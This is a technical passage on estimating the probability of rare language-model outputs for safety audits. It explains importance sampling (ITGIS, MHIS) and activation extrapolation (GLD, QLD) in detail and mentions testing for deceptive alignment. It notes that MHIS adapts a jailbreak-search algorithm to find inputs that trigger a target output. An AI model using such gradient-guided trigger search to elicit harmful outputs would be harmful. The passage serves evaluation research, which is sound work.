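|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral comparison of methods | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Stress-testing on the rarest events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 22 |
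| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 100 to 350,000 |

The settings for a catastrophic-risk audit are hard to defend as the only ones used for scoring. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the penalty for an overestimate can't exceed a fixed limit. At $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$ the limit is 1/6, so a program that gave every token a probability of 1 would score about 0.17. A method whose estimates were all 1.5 times too low would score no better, and a factor of 1.5 is about the size of the random error in the reference values for the rarest tokens. The program's answers would not help an auditor decide which of a thousand possible failures to investigate first. Reporting a symmetric score alongside the cautious one would reveal that the program's estimates are poor.

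False alarms are a particular problem when testing for deceptive alignment. For these tests, Wu and Hilton suggest an input distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive in use. They note that the definition of catastrophe would then have to be so strict that no model could satisfy it by accident.

The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Wu and Hilton chose it because it is proper and sensitive to small probabilities, and neither reason concerns that ratio. Parulekar and Liu describe a way to choose the ratio, in which the user picks the smallest error factor that matters, decides how many times worse it is to be too low than too high by that factor, and solves for $\alpha$. Someone who considers a tenfold underestimate five times as bad as a tenfold overestimate would set $\alpha$ just above 2.

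Gneiting argues that people who request a forecast should say in advance which scoring function they will use or which quantity they want, because forecasters can't otherwise know which number to report. Researchers who compare estimation methods have another reason to announce the loss in advance, because the best method at $\alpha = 1.5$ is not always the best at $\alpha = 2$, and anyone who picks the loss after seeing the results can often choose which method wins.

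## Importance sampling over tokens guided by gradients

ITGIS and MHIS, the two gradient-based methods that Wu and Hilton tested, are forms of importance sampling. They sample inputs from a distribution that produces the rare output more often, then weight the samples to correct for the change in distribution.

### Reweighting the hits

Let $P$ be the unknown probability of the target token. From here on, $p(x)$ is the probability of an input $x$ under the original input distribution, and $q(x)$ is its probability under the importance distribution, the one the tester samples from. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing, so

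$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A tester can therefore sample from $q$, give each hit the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, and average over all the samples. The answer is right on average for any $q$ that gives every triggering input some probability. The choice of $q$ affects only the variance, but it can affect it enormously.

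Suppose an input has eight positions, each position holds a trigger token with probability 0.1, and the model outputs the target only when all eight triggers are present. Then $P = 0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. Now raise each of the eight probabilities to 0.9. A sample hits with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$, and each hit has the weight $(0.1/0.9)^8 = 2.3 \times 10^{-8}$. The product of the two is $10^{-8}$, as it should be. With 1,000 samples the relative standard error is

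$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.43}{0.43 \times 1000}} \approx 3.6\%.$$

Naive sampling would need about 76 billion samples to do as well.

Raising the probabilities to 1 would be even better. Every sample would then be a triggering input with a weight of exactly $10^{-8}$, so one sample would give the answer. In general, the ideal importance distribution is the original distribution restricted to the triggering inputs, with $q^*(x) = p(x)/P$ for those inputs and 0 for all others. We can't write it down without already knowing $P$, but we can try to approximate it. Hilton describes the ideal as raising the probability of all triggering inputs by the same factor.

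He also warns against concentrating on a tiny subset of them. Suppose that in the example the model also outputs the target for a second set of eight tokens, each with an original probability of 0.1, so $P$ is $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Raising each token of the first set to 0.9 leaves 0.1 for all other tokens at that position. If those shrink in proportion, each token of the second set falls to 0.011, and all eight appear together with probability $2.3 \times 10^{-16}$. The tester will never see this and will report $10^{-8}$, half the true value. The standard error will still be 3.6%, because it is computed only from hits of the first kind. The estimator remains unbiased in theory, because a hit of the second kind would have a weight of 43 million.

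Estimating how often a model breaks requires a representative sample of the inputs that break it, whereas an attacker needs only one such input.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of interest and the one sampled. For a rare event, the distribution of interest is $q^*$, so $D$ is the average of $\ln(q^*/q)$ over draws from $q^*$. If the tester samples from the original input distribution, $q = p$, then $D = \ln(1/P)$ and the estimate takes about $1/P$ samples, which agrees with ordinary counting. In the eight-trigger example, $D$ is 0.84 and $e^D$ is about 2.

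The benchmark allows 65,536 samples, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 11. When positions are independent, their divergences add up, so for an input of 33 tokens the divergence can be at most about a third of a unit per token. At half a unit per token, the estimate would need about 15 million samples.

### Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling

ITGIS keeps the tokens independent and changes only how likely each one is. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the new probability is

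$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right),$$

where $s_i(v)$ is a score for how much the token helps the target and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, notes that this temperature has nothing to do with the one at which the model runs, which is always 0.

The scores come from the gradient of the target logit with respect to the input, which gives a linear guess at the effect of each possible token at each position. (The guess is only good up to a constant for each position, but the constant disappears when the new probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.) One input's gradient reflects the other tokens that happen to be in that input, so ITGIS uses the average over many inputs:

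$$s_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q}\left[\nabla_{x'} M_t(x')\right]_{i,v}.$$

At $T = 1$, if one token scores 3 points higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. Raising a trigger token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies its odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9, which takes a score advantage of $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$. A token with an original probability of 0 stays at 0, so the method never samples an input that the original distribution rules out.

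ARC justifies the exponential form on the grounds that, of all possible distributions, this $q$ maximizes the average score minus $T$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. A high temperature $T$ therefore keeps $q$ close to $p$, while a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens.

The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over inputs drawn from $q$, and $q$ depends on the scores. ITGIS deals with this by starting from a crude version and refining it:

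1. Set every score to 0, which makes $q$ equal to $p$.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current $q$, run the model on each one, and compute the gradient of the target logit.
3. Compute the importance sampling estimate for this batch, using the $q$ that produced it.
4. Average the gradients over the batch, combine them with the gradients of earlier batches to get new scores, and compute a new $q$ from those.
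5. Go back to step 2 until there have been 256 batches, then return the average of the 256 estimates.

Step 4 combines the gradients in a moving average with a decay of 0.9, so each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. After many batches, the latest seven supply about half the total weight. Averaging smooths out the noise in any one batch, and the decay reduces the influence of early gradients, which come from inputs that were far from producing the rare output.

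ITGIS is exactly unbiased, even though it updates $q$ as it runs. The $q$ for each batch depends only on earlier batches, so the expected value of the next batch's estimate is $P$, whatever those earlier batches were. This would fail if the method computed $q$ from a batch and then used it to weight that same batch.

An unbiased estimator can still give inaccurate results in a typical run. The first batch is naive sampling and nearly always contributes 0. If no input in the first ten batches produces the target token, the final average is about 4% low. Very occasionally, one of those early inputs does produce it, with a weight near 1, and adds $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to the estimate. For a token of probability $10^{-9}$, the result is then 15,000 times too high.

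### Tokens that matter only in combination

ITGIS scores each token by its average effect across the possible values of the rest of the input. This average can hide a large effect that depends on another token. Wu gives the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same.

For example, suppose each of the last two positions holds one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, and the target logit is 10 when they match and 0 otherwise. The model outputs the target only on a match, so $P = 1/1000$. (That is not rare, but requiring three such matches would bring it down to $10^{-9}$.) Putting "cat" in the last position helps only when the token before it is also "cat", which is true of one input in 1,000, so its average effect on the logit is $10/1000 = 0.01$. Every other token has the same average effect, so all the scores are equal, $q$ stays equal to $p$,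 and ITGIS reduces to naive sampling with the extra computation of gradients.

At a low enough temperature, the circular definition has other solutions, in which both positions hold the same single token almost every time. These solutions are worse because nearly every sample hits, but each hit has a weight of about $10^{-6}$. The estimate is then a thousand times too low, with hardly any visible scatter to suggest an error.

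Among distributions that sample tokens independently, leaving the two positions uniform gives the importance sampling estimate its lowest variance for this event. So no distribution of the kind ITGIS uses can beat naive sampling here, however well it is tuned.

### Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling

MHIS scores whole inputs. The natural score for an input is the target logit itself, which gives

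$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)\right].$$

In the matching example, at $T = 1$, this multiplies the relative probability of every matching pair by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. About 96% of samples from $q$ then match, and all 1,000 matching pairs are equally likely.

If the target logit were a sum of one contribution per token, the exponential would factor into a product and $q$ would be the same distribution that ITGIS finds at the same temperature. The methods differ only to the extent that tokens interact in their effect on the logit.

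Sampling from this $q$ is harder because it no longer splits into separate distributions for each position. Calculating $Z$ exactly would require running the model on every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool for such cases, needs only ratios of probabilities, in which $Z$ cancels. It takes a random walk through the inputs that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to $q(x)$.

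MHIS starts from an ordinary random input and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one token position $i$ at random.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the target logit at that position, which gives a number $g_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary.
3. Propose a replacement token, drawn with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\exp(g_v/T)$.
4. Accept or reject the change. After a rejection, the current input counts again.

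The proposal in steps 1 to 3 adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. This proposal uses the gradient from the current input alone. If the second-last token is already "cat", the gradient can show that "cat" would be a good last token, which the average in ITGIS can't show.

Step 4 corrects for the fact that the gradient is only a guess. Write $\phi(x' \mid x)$ for the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The walk accepts the change with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

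$$r = \frac{q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)} = \frac{p_i(x'_i)}{p_i(x_i)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{M_t(x') - M_t(x)}{T}\right) \cdot \frac{\phi(x \mid x')}{\phi(x' \mid x)}.$$

The first two factors favor changes that make the input more probable under $q$. The last one compensates for proposals that are easier to make in one direction than in the other, and it requires the gradient at the proposed input as well as the current one. Substituting the proposal from step 3 makes the $p_i$ terms cancel:

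$$r = \exp\left(\frac{\left[M_t(x') - M_t(x)\right] - \left[g_{\text{new}} - g'_{\text{old}}\right]}{T}\right) \cdot \frac{N}{N'}.$$

Here $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient entry for the new token at the current input, $g'_{\text{old}}$ is the entry for the old token at the proposed input, and $N$ and $N'$ are the sums that normalize the two proposals. The first bracket is the actual change in the logit, and the second is the change predicted from the gradients. If the logit were linear, the two would be equal, $N$ would equal $N'$, and the walk would accept every proposal. If a replacement was predicted to raise the logit substantially but didn't, $r$ is small and the walk usually rejects it.

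The early steps of the walk still depend on its random starting point, so MHIS discards them as burn-in. It runs 32 walks in parallel, drops the first 1,024 steps of each, and records the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs. Wu and Hilton say in their slides that the walk gives samples from $q$ once it has mixed, which means it has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters, but 1,024 steps are not guaranteed to be enough for this.

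The recorded inputs are also far from independent, since each differs from the previous one by at most one token. Each step picks one of 33 positions at random, so it takes about 135 steps on average to try every position at least once. The recorded part of each walk is long enough for roughly 15 such rounds.

### From the walk to an estimate

Each recorded hit needs the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. From the definition of $q$,

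$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = Z\exp\left(-\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The inputs that $q$ favors most, those with the highest target logit, get the smallest weights.

The last line of the MHIS pseudocode, which Wu repeats in his thesis, inverts the importance weight. It multiplies each hit by $\exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z$, which is $q/p$. In the matching example, that would give an estimate of about 915 for a probability of 1/1000. The formula in the accompanying text has $p/q$, so this is probably a slip in the pseudocode, but anyone who implements the method from it should use $p/q$ instead.

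That leaves $Z$. It is an average over the original distribution, and estimating it from fresh samples would use up more of the budget. MHIS gets it from the inputs it has already recorded, by way of the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)\right] = \sum_x \frac{p(x)\exp(M_t(x)/T)}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

So $Z$ is the reciprocal of the average of $\exp(-M_t/T)$ over the walk. Putting this into the importance sampling estimate gives

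$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} \exp(-M_t(x)/T)}{\sum_{\text{all recorded inputs}} \exp(-M_t(x)/T)}.$$

The MHIS estimate is therefore a weighted share of hits, which always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an ITGIS estimate can in principle exceed 1. The inputs with the lowest target logits have the largest weights. These are the ordinary inputs that $q$ is designed to avoid, so the denominator can depend on a few of them.

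If the walk records only hits, the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a match in the earlier example raised the target logit by 20 instead of 10. Under $q$, only about two inputs in a million would fail to match. Most runs of 65,536 samples would contain only hits, and the estimate would be 1 instead of 1/1000.

Wu writes that how $Z$ is estimated matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps. That may well be true on the benchmark, where the fitted correction described earlier also removes any error in $Z$ that scales all of a distribution's estimates by the same factor. A developer without known answers couldn't fit this correction, so that error would remain.

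Unlike ITGIS, MHIS is only approximately unbiased. Its estimate approaches the true probability as the walks get longer, but in a finite run the inputs don't follow $q$ exactly, and estimating $Z$ adds further bias.

ITGIS requires the exact probability of every input sequence. MHIS needs only the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ for its acceptance test, since $p(x)$ cancels from the weights. Parulekar and Liu's objection that importance sampling requires exact probabilities therefore applies to ITGIS but is too strong for MHIS. According to ARC, independent tokens are necessary to define ITGIS but only convenient for MHIS, because they make it easy to draw proposals. In principle, MHIS could be adapted to inputs generated by another language model.

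### Choosing the temperature

Both methods depend heavily on $T$. Return to the eight triggers, and suppose that each one adds 4.4 to the target logit and that the logit is otherwise unaffected. The two methods then use the same $q$:

| $T$ | Probability of each trigger | Chance of all eight | Expected hits in 65,536 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.0000039 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0039 | 256 |
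| 1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 28,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 64,800 |

At $T = 5$ the estimate is usually 0. Lower temperatures give more hits, which is enough for ITGIS when there is only one way to trigger the output. When there are several, a low temperature makes ITGIS concentrate its samples on the one with the highest scores and miss the rest. At low temperatures, the MHIS random walk can also get stuck. To move from one matching pair to another, it has to pass through a pair that doesn't match. At $T = 1$, if a match adds 20 to the logit, it would take that step about twice in a million tries.

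Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5, evenly spaced on a log scale. They kept the one with the lowest Itakura–Saito loss on 100 random tokens whose probabilities lay between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, all more common than the test targets. They chose a temperature separately for each combination of method, model and input distribution, 48 in all. The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.30 to 5 for ITGIS and from 0.67 to 3.34 for MHIS. Wu and Hilton used the same temperatures, without retuning, when they evaluated both methods on log-space squared error.

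The best temperature for a common token may not suit a rare one. In the example above, an easier event that needs only three of the triggers has a probability of $10^{-3}$. At $T = 5$, it would produce about 616 hits and a relative error of 4%, but the eight-trigger event would produce no hits in 77% of runs. Wu and Hilton think more effort, including tuning on rarer tokens, would probably have improved both methods moderately.

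For the hex distribution on the 4-layer model, ITGIS did best at $T = 5$, the highest temperature in the sweep, where the scores have the least influence. This suggests that the average gradient was a poor guide to which hexadecimal characters mattered, perhaps because no single character mattered much by itself.

Another limitation of both methods is that they raise the target logit, but the model outputs the target only if its logit is higher than all the others. Both methods therefore favor an input that raises the target logit and a competing token's logit equally, even though this brings the model no closer to outputting the target.

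### When no triggering input turns up

Only inputs on which the model produces the target contribute to an importance sampling estimate. If none of the sampled inputs do this, the estimate is 0, whether the true probability is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-60}$. Parulekar and Liu report that this often happens with ITGIS and MHIS on the rarest targets.

A zero from naive sampling sets an upper bound on $P$, but a zero from importance sampling only limits how often the event happens under $q$, so it can be less informative. Suppose misleading gradients have raised the probabilities of irrelevant tokens at eight positions to 0.9. The event depends on three other tokens at three of those positions, and their probabilities have fallen from 0.1 to 0.011 as a result. The event has a probability of one in a thousand under the original distribution. Naive sampling would find it about 65 times, but importance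 sampling from this $q$ would miss it in 91% of runs. ITGIS has some protection because its first batch comes from the original distribution, but that batch contains only 256 inputs.

With a better search, importance sampling could do better than ITGIS and MHIS in some cases. ARC describes both methods as simple compared with others in the literature, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo. It did not try that method because it was more interested in methods that don't search for examples. But any search is hopeless for some models, such as one that computes a cryptographic hash.

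Researchers who apply importance sampling to whole completions must also train a model as the importance distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause each response partway through, copy the partial responses that look promising, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. If none of the finished responses shows the behavior, their estimate is still 0.

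## Extrapolating from activations and logits

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton call such methods "non-constructive" in their slides. The tester fits a probability distribution to activations or logits from ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of its probability lies where the target token has the highest logit. More inputs reduce the sampling error in the fit, but not the error from fitting a distribution with the wrong shape.

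Wu and Hilton tested two extrapolation methods. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, reduces each input to a single number, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the whole final activation.

### A bell curve for the logit gap

For each sampled input, GLD records the gap between the target logit and the top logit,

$$\Delta_t(x) = M_t(x) - \max_i M_i(x),$$

which is 0 when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. Suppose that over 65,536 inputs the gap has a mean of $\mu = -12$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2.4$. A gap of 0 is then 5 standard deviations above the mean. If the gap followed a Gaussian distribution, the probability of a value at least that high would be

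$$\Pr[\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) \ge 0] = \Phi(\mu/\sigma) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Naive sampling with the same inputs would have only a 2% chance of a single hit.

If the gap really were Gaussian, sampling error in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would shift this estimate by only about 7%. The estimate could be much further off if rare outputs arise in a different way from ordinary ones. For example, if one input in a million contained a phrase that always makes the model output the target, the true probability would be at least $10^{-6}$, more than three times the estimate. But 94% of samples of this size would contain no such input, and the error could not be detected from those samples.

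The version that Wu and Hilton scored has a slightly different form:

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)^2 + b\right) + c.$$

With $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the squared term is $z^2/2$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and 0. This gives the Gaussian density, which is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$. The density approximates the tail probability well up to a nearly constant factor, since the ratio of $e^{-z^2/2}$ to the tail probability rises only from about 11 at 4 standard deviations to about 15 at 6. A single value of $b$ near $-2.6$ corrects for most of this factor. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a very small spread, and $c$ sets a floor.

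Wu and Hilton fitted all four constants to the known probabilities of each distribution's target tokens, so the scored method doesn't have to rely on the Gaussian being accurate. For example, a target 5 standard deviations away gets a probability about 500 times higher at $a = 0.5$ than at $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$, as if the tail were much heavier.

### Whitening the activations

QLD runs the model on $n = 65{,}536$ inputs, stores the final activation $v(x)$ for each, and computes the activations' mean $\mu$ (now a vector) and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Entry $(j,k)$ of $\Sigma$ is the average product of the deviations of coordinates $j$ and $k$ from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the others show which coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

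Distances between raw activations can be misleading. Parulekar and Liu found that in these small models, as in large ones, a few activation coordinates vary by orders of magnitude more than the rest. Whitening is a change of coordinates that gives every coordinate the same variance and removes the correlations between them. QLD finds a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ and sets

$$u = A^{-1}(v - \mu), \qquad v = Au + \mu.$$

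The whitened activation $u$ has mean 0, each of its coordinates has variance 1, and no two of them are correlated. (In practice, the algorithm adds a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before computing $A$, which keeps $A$ invertible.)

As an example, take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One way to whiten them is to keep $u_1 = v_1$ and set

$$u_2 = \frac{v_2 - 0.9\,v_1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}}.$$

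The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are equally far from the mean in the original coordinates. After whitening, the first is about 2.1 from the mean and the second about 8.9, because the coordinates usually have the same sign. Distance in whitened space therefore measures how unusual an activation is, given the variances and correlations.

### The region where the target wins

Write $w_i$ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $i$. The target token beats a rival $i$ when

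$$(Au + \mu) \cdot (w_t - w_i) > 0.$$

This condition is linear in $u$, so the activations that satisfy it form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. The target token's logit must exceed those of all 48,261 other tokens, so the acceptance region $S$ is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces in 512 dimensions. Any intersection of half-spaces is convex, so the straight line between any two points in $S$ stays in $S$.

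QLD next looks for the point in $S$ closest to the origin. If whitened activations were Gaussian, their density would fall with distance from the origin as $e^{-|u|^2/2}$, so this point would be the most likely activation among those that produce the target.

Wu and Hilton search for it by repeated projection. In outline, they start from a point outside the region, pick a condition that the point violates, and move the point by the shortest route to that condition's boundary. They repeat this until the point violates no conditions. Satisfying one condition can break another, so they may have to return to the same boundary several times.

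Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code for this step. The code should have ignored tiny violations caused by rounding, but it counted even points just inside a boundary as violations. Fixing the bug improved QLD's scores over those Wu and Hilton had published.

### Recombining the samples

Let $d$ be the unit vector in the direction of the shortest accepting vector. QLD splits each whitened activation into a part along $d$ and a remainder:

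$$u^{(i)} = s_i d + b^{(i)}, \qquad s_i = d \cdot u^{(i)}.$$

The number $s_i$ says how far the activation extends along $d$. The remainder $b^{(i)}$ is perpendicular to $d$ and contains the other 511 dimensions' worth of information. QLD then pretends that the two are independent, so that any $s_i$ could have occurred with any $b^{(j)}$. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of them in the acceptance region:

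$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\left\{(i,j) : s_i d + b^{(j)} \in S\right\}.$$

A case with four samples shows how this can work when no sampled input produces the target:

| Sample | Its value of $s$ | Values of $s$ with which its remainder gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | above 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | above 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | above 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.5 | none |

Naive sampling would return 0, because no sample's value reaches its own limit. But the value 2.0 from sample 1 reaches the limit for the remainder of sample 2, and both 2.0 and 1.1 reach the limit for the remainder of sample 3. Three of the 16 combinations therefore produce the target, so QLD returns $3/16$, or about 0.19.

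With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD uses the convexity of $S$ to avoid checking each one. For a fixed remainder, every logit changes at a constant rate as $s$ increases, so each other token sets at most one limit on $s$, either a minimum or a maximum. The target has the highest logit when $s$ is between the highest minimum and the lowest maximum, which is a single interval, possibly empty or unbounded. After sorting the $n$ values of $s$ once, QLD can count those in an interval with two binary searches of about 16 steps each. Once the intervals are known, the remaining work grows roughly as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$.

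Most of the computation for each target goes into finding the intervals. Computing them directly means multiplying every remainder by the 512 × 48,262 unembedding matrix, which takes about $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ operations for 65,536 remainders. That would be nearly all of the operations that Parulekar and Liu counted for QLD.

QLD can still return 0 if no combination falls in the acceptance region. With $n = 2^{16}$ runs, its smallest positive estimate is $1/n^2 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. Because this is below the benchmark's minimum of $10^{-9}$, Wu and Hilton expected that many runs to be enough for QLD across the whole range. Wu also tried replacing one of the two sets of sampled parts with a Gaussian fitted to its mean and covariance. This gives a positive estimate even when every synthetic activation is far from the acceptance region, but it did worse than standard QLD.

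### How many samples recombining saves

Recombining helps only if both parts of the activation contribute to the rare output. Suppose that the output occurs when

$$\alpha a + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, b > c,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now independent standard Gaussian numbers that measure how strongly the two parts favor the target. The weights are chosen to give the sum a variance of 1, and $\alpha^2$ is the share of that variance due to $a$. At $\alpha = 1$, only the first part matters.

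The probability of the event is roughly $p \approx e^{-c^2/2}$, if one ignores factors that change slowly. This gives $c \approx \sqrt{2 \ln(1/p)}$. The largest of $n$ standard Gaussian draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, by the same approximation. QLD can combine the largest $a$ with the largest $b$ even if they came from different inputs, so its best synthetic sample reaches

$$\left(\alpha + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\right)\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

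Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $n$ gives Wu and Hilton's rough formula for the number of samples required:

$$n \approx p^{-1/\left(\alpha + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\right)^2}.$$

For an event 5 standard deviations from the mean, with $p = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, the formula gives:

| Share of variance from $a$ | Power of $1/p$ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3.5 million |
| 99% | 0.83 | 290,000 |
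| 90% | 0.63 | 12,000 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1,900 |

With no split, QLD needs as many samples as naive sampling. An equal split reduces that number to its square root, and a 90–10 split still achieves most of the reduction.

These sample counts only make a first hit likely, so a reliable estimate needs more samples. With 1,900 samples and an even split, there are about 3.5 million combinations and one hit on average. But the combinations are not independent, because each value of $a$ occurs in 1,900 of them. A set of samples with one unusually large value can therefore produce many hits, while most sets produce none.

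The same dependence limits QLD at the benchmark's budget. In this example, most hits need both $a$ and $b$ to be near 3.5 or above, and only about 13 of 65,536 draws of each are that large, so the estimate depends on a few dozen numbers. Its relative standard error is about 55%, the same as naive sampling would have with 11 million inputs. That is about 170 times as many inputs as QLD ran, a large gain but far less than the 65,536-fold gain that its 4.3 billion combinations suggest.

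Splitting the activation into $k$ parts would give $n^k$ synthetic samples and, if each part contributed equally, reduce the number of real samples needed to about $p^{-1/k}$. With three such parts, that number would fall from 3.5 million to about 150. Wu split the activation into 1 and 511 dimensions because the sorting method works only when one of the two parts is a single number. Each additional split would also require another independence assumption.

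Choosing $d$ as the shortest accepting vector doesn't guarantee an even split. If only one rival mattered, the acceptance region would be a half-space, the shortest vector would be perpendicular to its boundary, and $s$ alone would decide the outcome. This is the case $\alpha = 1$, in which QLD saves nothing. With thousands of rivals, the remainder usually matters too, because it can raise another token's logit above the target's. Wu and Hilton chose this direction after trying several, including the target token's unembedding column, converted to whitened coordinates, and the mean of a standard Gaussian restricted to the acceptance region.

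### Uncorrelated parts may still be dependent

Whitening guarantees that $s$ and the remainder are uncorrelated, but QLD requires them to be independent. Being uncorrelated implies independence if the activations are jointly Gaussian, but not necessarily otherwise.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when one feature is present in the part along $d$ and another is present in the remainder. Each feature occurs on one input in 1,000, but they never occur together. Their correlation is $-0.001$, so whitening hardly changes them. QLD would still combine them and report a probability of about $10^{-6}$ for an output the model never gives.

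Dependence can also cause underestimates. If some inputs produce extreme values in both parts at once, with random signs, the parts are still uncorrelated, but joint extremes are more common than QLD assumes. Parulekar and Liu found overestimates in QLD, which suggests that recombining creates more winning activations than it misses.

The activations are probably not close to Gaussian. Wu tried to estimate the probabilities by passing means and covariances through the network layer by layer, and reports that this did poorly because the activations were "highly non-Gaussian", especially when the input distribution allowed few distinct inputs. Parulekar and Liu point to heavy tails (extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian) and to the few coordinates that vary far more than the rest. Whitening equalizes the variances but can leave the heavy tails and the dependence between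 coordinates.

These problems affect the two methods differently. A heavy tail in the logit gap invalidates GLD's calculation. QLD doesn't assume that either part is Gaussian, because it reuses the sampled values, so a heavy tail in one part alone does no harm as long as the sample includes enough of it. QLD fails when the unusual values in one part depend on those in the other. Its choice of $d$ does assume a Gaussian distribution, since the shortest vector is the most likely accepting activation only if density falls with distance as it does in a Gaussian.

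QLD may also create synthetic activations that no input can produce. In the icl distribution, for example, the final activation presumably contains information about the letter the next word should start with. QLD can combine the part along $d$ from a prompt that ends in "R for" with the remainder from a prompt that ends in "T for", although no prompt ends in both. If such mixtures favor the target token, QLD counts them in its probability estimate as if real inputs had produced them.

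LayerNorm, the normalization step before the unembedding, makes the mismatch more general. It rescales each activation to a standard length, apart from fixed adjustments learned in training, and most recombined activations don't have that length. Length alone doesn't affect the order of the logits, since doubling an activation doubles all of them. But because the length is fixed, the two parts can't vary entirely independently. Parulekar and Liu's own method replaces recombination with an explicit heavy-tailed distribution, and it avoids this constraint by using activations from before LayerNorm. They still regard the gap between continuous activations and discrete inputs as a fundamental limitation of all activation-space methods.

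### More samples don't remove the error

Wu and Hilton tested whether sampling error was QLD's main problem by giving it far more samples than the benchmark allows. Its loss leveled off above the losses of ITGIS and MHIS, so they concluded that the independence assumption was a poor one for their choice of $d$.

As $n$ grows, QLD's estimate approaches the probability of the target when $s$ and the remainder come from two separately drawn inputs. This equals the true probability if the two parts are independent. Otherwise it usually differs, and running more inputs doesn't remove the difference. Because the fitted correction removes any uniform bias before scoring, a plateau in the loss means the error also varies from token to token.

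The height of the plateau is less certain, because Wu and Hilton measured it before Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the search for $d$. The bug can't explain why more samples stopped helping, since any direction would eventually give the right answer if the parts were independent. But a better direction might divide the activation into parts that are closer to independent, and so lower the plateau.

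Parulekar and Liu also ran the corrected QLD five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical token, the estimates from different runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%, while the average error varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. The agreement between runs is further evidence that sampling error is small, unless all five runs reused the same stored batch of activations. In that case, it shows only that the search for $d$ gives consistent results, not how much the estimates would change with a fresh set of inputs.

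## How the four methods compared

Wu and Hilton ran GLD, QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on all 24 pairs of model and input distribution. They fitted the correction to each method's estimates, then averaged the method's Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. Lower is better. The first row gives the lowest loss possible when every target token in a distribution is assigned the same probability.

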